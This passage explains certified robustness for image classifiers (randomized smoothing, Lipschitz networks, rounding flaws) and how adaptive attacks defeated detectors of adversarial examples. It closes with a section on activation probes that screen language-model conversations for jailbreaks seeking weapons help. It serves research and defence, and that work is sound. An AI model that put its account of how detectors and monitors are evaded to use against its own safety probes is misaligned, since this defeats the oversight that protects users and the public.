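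Exact methods avoid this uncertainty, but they solve an NP-hard problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 units and that no bounding method had worked on ImageNet. Training a network to have tight bounds also limited what it could learn. Wong, Kolter and their co-authors found that many weights in such networks became zero.

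### The smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues certified a different classifier instead. They take any network f, the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier g by a vote:

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often, where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every pixel value. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had introduced the technique and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their proof gave a much smaller radius than the one Cohen and colleagues derived.

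With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 size of about 28, far larger than an attacker's change of 0.5 or 1. A change that small hardly affects the distribution of noisy images that the classifier votes on.

To state the guarantee, let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that f returns the winning class A on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be an upper limit for every other class. Then g returns A for every image within an L2 distance R of x, where

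R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice, researchers set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which can have any size or design. Its gradients can be as misleading as those of k-WTA, because the proof does not use them.

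### Why the radius holds

Suppose that the base classifier f returns class A on 99% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The smoothed classifier changes its answer only if f returns A on half or fewer of the noisy copies around the new centre. To prove robustness for two classes, we find how low that share could fall for the worst possible f.

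The worst-case f returns A on a region that contains 99% of the noise around x and as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. A lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, for choosing between two statistical hypotheses, implies that this region consists of the points that are most likely under the first distribution relative to the second. For two Gaussians with equal spread, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

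In the example, the boundary lies 1.16 from x, and the share of votes for A at the new centre is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.99) − ‖δ‖₂ / 0.5 )

In the worst-case network, a change of 0.5 lowers the share of votes to 91%, a change of 1.0 lowers it to 63%, and a change of 1.16 lowers it to half. Every real network keeps at least that share, so no attack with a change smaller than 1.16 can succeed.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any change longer than the radius, the flat-boundary classifier has the same vote at x but gives a different answer after the change, so the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A particular network may still be robust to larger changes. For a linear base classifier, the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The classifier worked by hand had a score of 0.9 and a weight vector of length 0.554, so its boundary is 0.9/0.554 = 1.62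 away. With noise of 0.5, about 99.94% of noisy copies get a positive score, and the formula also gives 1.62.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the guess A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
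3. From this count, calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A with the radius σ Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labeled A, the lower limit on the probability of A is about 0.989, and with noise of 0.5 the certified radius is 1.145. Certifying the example's full radius of 1.163 would require about 99,100 votes for A.

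Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses and say that higher confidence requires many more samples. But the same number of samples can give higher confidence if the radius is slightly smaller. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

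The number of samples limits the radius much more severely. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, they establish at 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.81 times the noise level, which Cohen and colleagues round to 4. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35 times the noise level.

The classifier needs fewer samples to make a prediction without a certificate. It classifies a small number of noisy copies of the image and abstains if no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet, with noise of 0.25 and 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The theorem applies to the ideal vote rather than the sampled one, so an attacker can still use a change slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to even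 and make the classifier abstain. The classifier will rarely return a wrong class, however. Cohen and colleagues note that a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear lead, would prevent these abstentions.

### From L2 to L-infinity

An L-infinity attacker may change each of d pixel values by up to ε, which moves the image an L2 distance of up to ε√d. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees robustness to an L-infinity budget of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is √3,072, or about 55.4, so the radius of 1.16 covers an L-infinity budget of only 0.021, which is below the usual 8/255 (0.031). The table gives the results for noise of 0.5 and several vote shares.

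| Top-class probability | L2 radius | L-infinity budget, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 7.1 |
| 0.9999 | 1.86 | 8.6 |

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally good guarantees for other norms. Two papers from 2020 largely ruled this out for L-infinity. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that when noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, the largest radius it can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, just as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allowed any noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They showed that for the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the variance of the noise on nearly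 every pixel value must grow in proportion to d. Dividing the L2 radius by √d therefore gives almost the best L-infinity guarantee that smoothing can provide.

An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Certifying it against changes of up to 8/255 per value requires an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

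These results are consistent with the smoothing theorem, which concerns L2 changes. They apply to guarantees that hold for all base classifiers, so a method that used some known property of the network could do better. Cohen and colleagues also observe that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much. Its √d is also four times as large, so if the extra pixels add no new detail, the L-infinity budget stays the same as images grow instead of shrinking.

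### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certificate that follows for a network with such scores. Under the L2 norm, the answer cannot change within a radius of

( highest score − second-highest score ) / ( L√2 )

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.2, the radius is 0.8/1.41, or 0.57. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the radius, and the guarantee requires no sampling and has no failure probability.

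Every standard network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. For ordinary networks, this bound is usually too large to be useful. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, put it between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰ for the deep networks common in smoothing. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, which keeps the product of the layers' constants close to the network's true constant.

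Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, which limited the method to small networks. Hu and colleagues update the matrices along paths that preserve orthogonality, using a fast approximation for small steps, and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts that move part of the signal to the next position. They prove that a shift, possibly with a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

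Smoothing controls a Lipschitz constant. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its share of the vote changes by at most 1/σ times the distance the image moves. Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem follows from this.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this training on ImageNet by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and giving the cleaned picture to a standard classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged.

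A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and gave higher accuracy. They suggest that further steps add invented detail and can only destroy information about the original picture.

The table gives ImageNet results. Each row uses the settings that worked best for that budget.

| Method | L2 budget | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
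|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing with diffusion, Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with diffusion, Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
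| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Smoothing with diffusion, Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% |

At a budget of 1.0, Hu and colleagues improved on the previous Lipschitz result of 14.2% but remained far below the 2022 smoothing result from Carlini and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because only Carlini and colleagues used models trained on extra data. At a budget of 3.0, the diffusion method was about ten points below the best earlier smoothing method.

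On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. A Lipschitz network trained with generated images reached 92.7% natural accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). The diffusion method, with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, reached 91.2% natural accuracy and 65.5% certified accuracy at the larger budget of 0.5.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 85.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1.0, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and nearly ten times faster certification. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. The guarantee therefore holds for the network itself only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error, a condition the original randomized smoothing theorem does not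 need.

These certificates miss very little robustness at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Changes of that size have an L2 length of at most 0.43, so the diffusion method's 65.5% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 applies to them too. Tsipras and colleagues measured 69.92% accuracy for their adversarially trained network under attack at the same budget, only about four points higher.

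At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the accuracy certified by smoothing is far below the best accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 75.28%. Certification at 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and none of the smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues compared certified more than 39.8% even at 1.0. One network that Voráček and Hein tested had a certified accuracy of 18.2% at 1.5 and 11.2% at 2.0, so its certified accuracy at 8/255 lies between those figures. Much of the gap between certified and AutoAttack accuracy comes from converting an L2 radius into an L-infinity one. The gap does not measure how far the certificates understate any one network's robustness, because the two accuracies come from different networks.

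Certification also reduces natural accuracy and takes a long time. Smoothing lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used from 88.6% to 82.8% at the smallest noise level and 60.0% at the largest. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card. The diffusion method processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on a faster card, so the 100,000 noisy copies needed for a single certificate took about two minutes. Neither drawback affects the validity of the theorem, but researchers often certify only 500 or 1,000 test images because certification is slow.

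### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used this to obtain large certificates for mislabelled pictures. Their Shadow Attack ignores the L2 budget and instead penalises changes that are rough, shift any colour by a large amount on average, or differ between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting change resembles a soft shadow and can look natural even when its L2 norm is very large.

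The attack averages the loss for a chosen wrong label over 400 noisy copies of the altered image and lowers that average to fool the smoothed classifier's vote as well as the base classifier. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled an image of a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
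|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii on average than the right ones. On ImageNet, their average radius was only slightly larger at the lowest noise level and no larger at the other two, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels there. Anyone who treated a large radius as a sign that the label was right would often be misled. As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, the attack is consistent with the theorem, because the altered pictures lie outside the certified radius of the originals and the smoothed classifier does give the same wrong answer everywhere within the certified radius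 of each altered picture.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input. A classifier that always returns the same class certifies every image but is useless. They also warn that people who hear of a "guarantee" may drop other precautions. If the attacker really is limited to the certified norm and radius, the certificate does show that the attack has not changed the label, because the original image lies within that radius of the altered one. A user who cannot enforce that limit does not have this assurance.

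Certificates can also help an attacker who can see them. A certified radius marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so the attacker can skip it and search further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that does this. It found the smaller adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. These examples lie outside the certified regions, so they are consistent with the theorem. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

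### Rounding errors

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples inside certified radii by moving an image to the edge of its radius and testing nearby values the computer can represent. They succeeded against more than half of random linear classifiers, whose certificates should be exact, and in up to 15% of attempts against an MNIST network with certificates from a leading verification program. These rates include any change whose computed size is within the radius. When the true size also had to be within it, the rates were lower but still above zero.

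Most of these violations are tiny, since many of the examples lie just inside the radius. With smoothing, the error can be as large as the radius itself. Voráček and Hein constructed a base classifier for a single pixel value x that returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and class 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer it holds for practically every noisy copy of the value a, because of the way those copies were rounded, but only for 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The vote at a is almost unanimous and gives a certified radius of 1.26 at noise 0.5. Yet the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the value 0, which is only 0.82 away.

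This trick also extends to whole images. One classifier had 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could hide such a component in an ordinary network and pass a certification test if it knew the test images in advance.

The theorem still holds because the computer does not carry out the procedure it describes. The proof needs the noise around two nearby images to overlap heavily. With rounding, each noisy pixel value can retain a little information about the original image, and this information adds up over thousands of values. Voráček and Hein estimate that a noisy copy of one CIFAR-10 image may have only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of another image that differs by at most two brightness steps per pixel value.

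Their remedy is to round the noisy image to whole brightness steps and draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and precomputed probabilities. This removes the faint traces. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and the false certificate of 1.26 fell to a valid 0.6. Results hardly changed for networks not designed to exploit rounding. At noise 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 50.2% with either method.

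## Detectors that read a network's internal signals

Many researchers expected detecting an altered image to be easier than labeling it correctly. Once a detector flags the image, the system can refuse to answer. An attack such as PGD is designed to change the network's final answer, so it might leave the signals inside the network in a state that ordinary images never produce. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's altered dog picture left a trace of this kind in the middle layers of their network.

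A detector has a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of unaltered images it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that flags every image has a perfect detection rate.

### Ten detectors tested in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. It considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is present, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its weights. Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually called C&W, looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, so they could measure how much larger the change has to be when a detector is present.

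Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The designers had mostly tested with weaker attacks such as FGSM. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could get past all ten. The table covers the four that use signals from inside the network.

| Detector | Signal | Detection when the attacker is unaware | Extra change needed with full knowledge |
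|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Hidden layers, read by a second network | CIFAR-10: 81%, with 28% false positives | CIFAR-10: 34% |
| Li and Li | Main directions of variation in hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 56%, with 40% false positives (first stage) | – |
| Feinman and colleagues, density | Closeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 86% |
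| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | Variation in the answers when random units are off | MNIST: 75%, CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: 80%, CIFAR-10: about 400% |

Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the examples made with simpler attacks. The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example was closer to the training images of its wrong class than the original image was to those of its own class.

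To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets

(d(x) + 1) × the highest ordinary logit

where d(x) is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and d(x) is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If d(x) is −0.3, it scores 7 and loses. The attacker then runs the usual attack on this enlarged classifier and aims at an ordinary wrong class. Any success fools both parts at once.

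The same construction worked poorly against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the examples. The detector calculates its uncertainty score from probabilities, which vary so much in size that the attack could not balance them against the size of the change to the image. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the merged classifier and looked for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all give the same wrong label, because uncertainty is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem more robust than it was.

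One of the detectors that read pixels relied on a misleading trace. On MNIST, adversarial examples differed clearly from ordinary digits along the directions in which the digits vary least. This difference came from the image borders, which are almost always black in MNIST but which attacks were free to change. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The LID detector, one of the seven methods with misleading gradients at ICLR 2018, looks at how an image's neighbours are arranged inside the network. For each layer it takes the activations that the image produces and measures their distances r₁ to r_k from those of the k nearest images in a batch of clean ones. The local intrinsic dimensionality is estimated as

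LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

Suppose k is 3. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. The value is high when the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, as they do around a point in a space with many dimensions. Xingjun Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for normal images, and trained a simple classifier on the values from all layers to tell the two apart.

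They also tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty for a high LID to the C&W objective. It never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the search for neighbours. The gradient gives the best direction for the image's current neighbours, but as the image changes, so do its neighbours, and that direction is no longer right.

Athalye and colleagues' successful attack ignored the detector and targeted only the classifier, continuing until the wrong class led by a wide margin. The detector passed 97% of these high-confidence examples as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images, and accuracy fell to 2% within a budget of 4/255. Their summary gives 5% at 8/255, but a larger budget can't make an attacker less successful, so the two figures probably come from different runs. A high LID was therefore a by-product of the attacks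 that Ma and colleagues had examined. Ma and colleagues had told Athalye and colleagues that they intended LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed a more carefully argued detector in *The Odds are Odd*. It adds random noise to the image many times and measures how the logits change. They reasoned that an attack's change is fitted very closely to one image, so noise should partly undo it and shift the logits back towards the true class, whereas an ordinary image should show no such shift towards another class.

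Measurements on CIFAR-10 supported this. An adversarial example was typically more than ten times closer to its original than to any other image. It was also slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than an ordinary image, so closeness to the boundary could not explain why the detector worked.

Let y be the class that the network predicts for image x, let i be any other class, and let z(x) be the logits. With η for the noise and E for the average over it, the statistic is

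E[ z(x + η)ᵢ − z(x + η)_y ] + [ z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ ]

The detector flags the image if the statistic exceeds a threshold for any class i. The values are rescaled for each pair of classes to make them comparable, which does not affect the argument. Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked this detector in their 2020 study of thirteen defences, separated the statistic's two terms. The first measures sensitivity to noise and is large when noisy copies tend to switch to class i. The second is the predicted class's lead over class i on the image itself, and is unusually large when the network is too confident. Their sum is the amount by which noise shrinks that lead.

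The table uses invented logits to show what different attacks do to the two terms. Suppose that the threshold is 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| C&W, smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Imitation of an ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

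PGD maximises the loss, so it keeps increasing the wrong class's lead long after the image has fooled the network. C&W stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary that noise moves it back across. Averaging PGD over the noise makes the wrong answer more stable but does not reduce the excessive lead. Each of these attacks therefore disturbs at least one term enough for the detector to flag the image.

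At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples with 0.2% false positives. A second step that guessed the original class raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.6% to 92.7%. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and averaged PGD over 100 noisy copies at each step. Detection fell to 71.4% with 4.5% false positives, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

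Their adaptive attack was the one in the table's fourth row, which handles the noise but keeps PGD's objective. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖₂²

so that the altered image would have the same logits as a normal one, including a normal lead. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one kind of noise, and 10% when it used ten kinds. (With more tests, each has to be less sensitive to keep false positives down.) When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%. The adversarial examples now looked more normal to the detector than normal images did, since it still flagged a few of those.

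Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had reached the same result independently. Their attack imitated the average logits of a class, both with and without noise. To test whether a better detector could learn to recognise the imitations, they trained a small network on the clean and noisy logits. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate.

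| Detector | Imitation attack | Attack that also targets this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' statistic | 2.2% | – |
| Small network trained on C&W-style examples | 1.6% | – |
| Small network trained on imitations | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Small network retrained for 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

In each of the 25 rounds, Hosseini and colleagues attacked the latest detector and then trained it on the resulting examples. The detector became much better at catching the old attack but hardly improved against a new one. They concluded that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but they tested only one small type of detector, attached to a network without adversarial training.

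### A constraint on the search

These failures have a common explanation. A network computes its hidden activations and logits from the input, which the attacker chooses. Without a detector, the attacker needs an image within the budget that the network mislabels. With a detector, the image's internal signals must also pass the detector's check, but those signals contain no information that the attacker doesn't already control.

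An attacker who targets both a classifier and its detector can make them fail on the same image, as in the merged classifier. If an attack fools the classifier 95% of the time and gets past the detector 1% of the time, the two together should fail about once in a hundred attempts, but only if the attacker chose the image without regard to the detector.

The attacker can often meet the extra condition easily. Matching a normal image's logits on CIFAR-10, for example, means hitting ten target values by adjusting 3,072 pixel values, but this doesn't guarantee that a solution exists within the budget. A detector could in principle reject every harmful image that the budget allows. Its designer would have to show that it does, just as a classifier's designer has to show that the classifier is robust.

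Evidence is independent if the attacker's change to the input cannot determine it. For example, a second camera that the attacker can't reach could photograph the same scene. A camera could also cryptographically sign each picture as it is taken, so that any later change to the file would be detectable. An online service can check an account's earlier activity. A second network given the same picture does not qualify, although its weaknesses may differ from the first one's. Fresh random noise does not qualify either, because an attacker who knows its distribution can average over it.

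### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. A classifier that can also reject inputs counts as robust on an image x with label y at budget ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. The paper proves that any such classifier can be converted into one that never rejects, is robust at ε/2 on every image where the original was robust at ε, and has at least the same natural accuracy.

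The new classifier handles an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, take an image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let x̂ be any image within ε/2 of it. If the detector gives x̂ a label, that label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

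distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector must either reject x′ or label it y. It did not reject x′, so the label is y. The new classifier is therefore correct on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. Unaltered images that the detector labelled correctly keep their labels through step 1, which gives the claim about natural accuracy.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that sends every bit three times can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn 000 into 111, but it can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what was received.

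The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to detectors that read pixels, logits or hidden layers. However, step 2 is slow for a deep network because it requires a hard search. At a radius of 4/255, an exhaustive search on CIFAR-10 would cover up to about 10²⁹³¹ images.

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, whose label is y, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ within ε. The point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point y, so the detector either rejects x̂ or accepts it with the label y. (The theorem is stated for any measure of distance, but this step needs a halfway point, which the usual norms provide.) The detector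 also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its natural accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

#### Checking old claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's reported results are plausible. A claim of 75% robust accuracy with detection at some perturbation budget implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, and researchers know roughly how robust the best classifiers are. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where designers had reported only separate error rates, he estimated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false positives, missed attacks and natural error from 100%. The table shows some of the results.

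| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier there (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
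| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the designers had tested only static attacks. The MNIST result of Raghuram and colleagues is impossible because a budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could swap one for the other.

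The Odds are Odd passes this test, yet attackers still reduced its detection rate to zero. The test can flag implausible results as suspicious, but a result that passes can be just as wrong. The 66% is based on results against the designers' own adaptive attack. Their headline figures against ordinary PGD would imply about 95%, which clearly fails the test.

The classifier implied by these detectors is extraordinarily slow, and Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out that slow classifiers could be far more robust than the fast ones in the comparison. He considers this unlikely because adversarially trained networks already do well on their training images and fail mainly on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computation. The implied classifier also uses its extra computation only when it classifies an input, after training is over.

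Certified results fit the theorem closely. One method certifies 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a separately developed detector certifies 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 and 16/255 respectively, they certify 33% and 32%. A detector may therefore cover twice the budget at about the same accuracy, and the certified detector does so at a practical speed.

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to every threat model. An adversarial patch, for example, is a sticker that completely changes one small area of a picture. Its size is usually measured as the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the inequality. The theorem also does not apply to a detector that uses evidence from outside the input.

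### Replies on behalf of detectors

Adversarial training makes it much harder to imitate a normal image. Earlier experiments found that small changes to an image can rarely give it another class's logits in a network trained this way. Tramèr and colleagues accept that their logit-matching attack would probably fail if The Odds are Odd used a robust classifier, but they leave open whether another attack would work. Much of the protection would then come from the training, so a fair test would have to compare the detector and robust classifier together against the robust classifier alone.

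A second reply is that real attackers may not have the detector's weights. Withholding them gave limited protection in the 2017 tests. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to build a substitute detector and trained the real one on the other half. Examples made against the substitute for Metzen and colleagues' detector fooled the real one 84% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 28% larger. For the dropout detector on MNIST, the rate was 90%, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger. These attackers knew the detector's design and had similar data. A detector whose design and data are also secret could be harder to evade, but its security would depend on keeping them secret.

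An extra condition can also force attacks to make larger changes, even if it can't prevent them. The dropout detector is the best example, since evading it on CIFAR-10 required a change five times as large. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the altered images still looked unchanged to people. If a threat model sets a small fixed limit on the change, a fivefold increase could make an attack fail.

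### Activation probes in deployed language models

AI companies now use detectors of this kind in products, where cost and the attacker's limited access matter a lot. The inputs are text prompts to large language models, and the attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. The attacker can write anything, so there is no perturbation budget and Tramèr's theorem does not apply to these systems.

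An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations as it processes text. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ( w · hₜ + b )

where hₜ is the list of activations at the t-th token (a word or piece of a word), w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. A separate language model that reads the same conversation can be more accurate but is far more expensive.

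*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads the model's internal signals screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage. That stage combines a probe with an external classifier, a language model trained to judge the text of the whole exchange. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a further check, so the first probe can be sensitive without causing many refusals.

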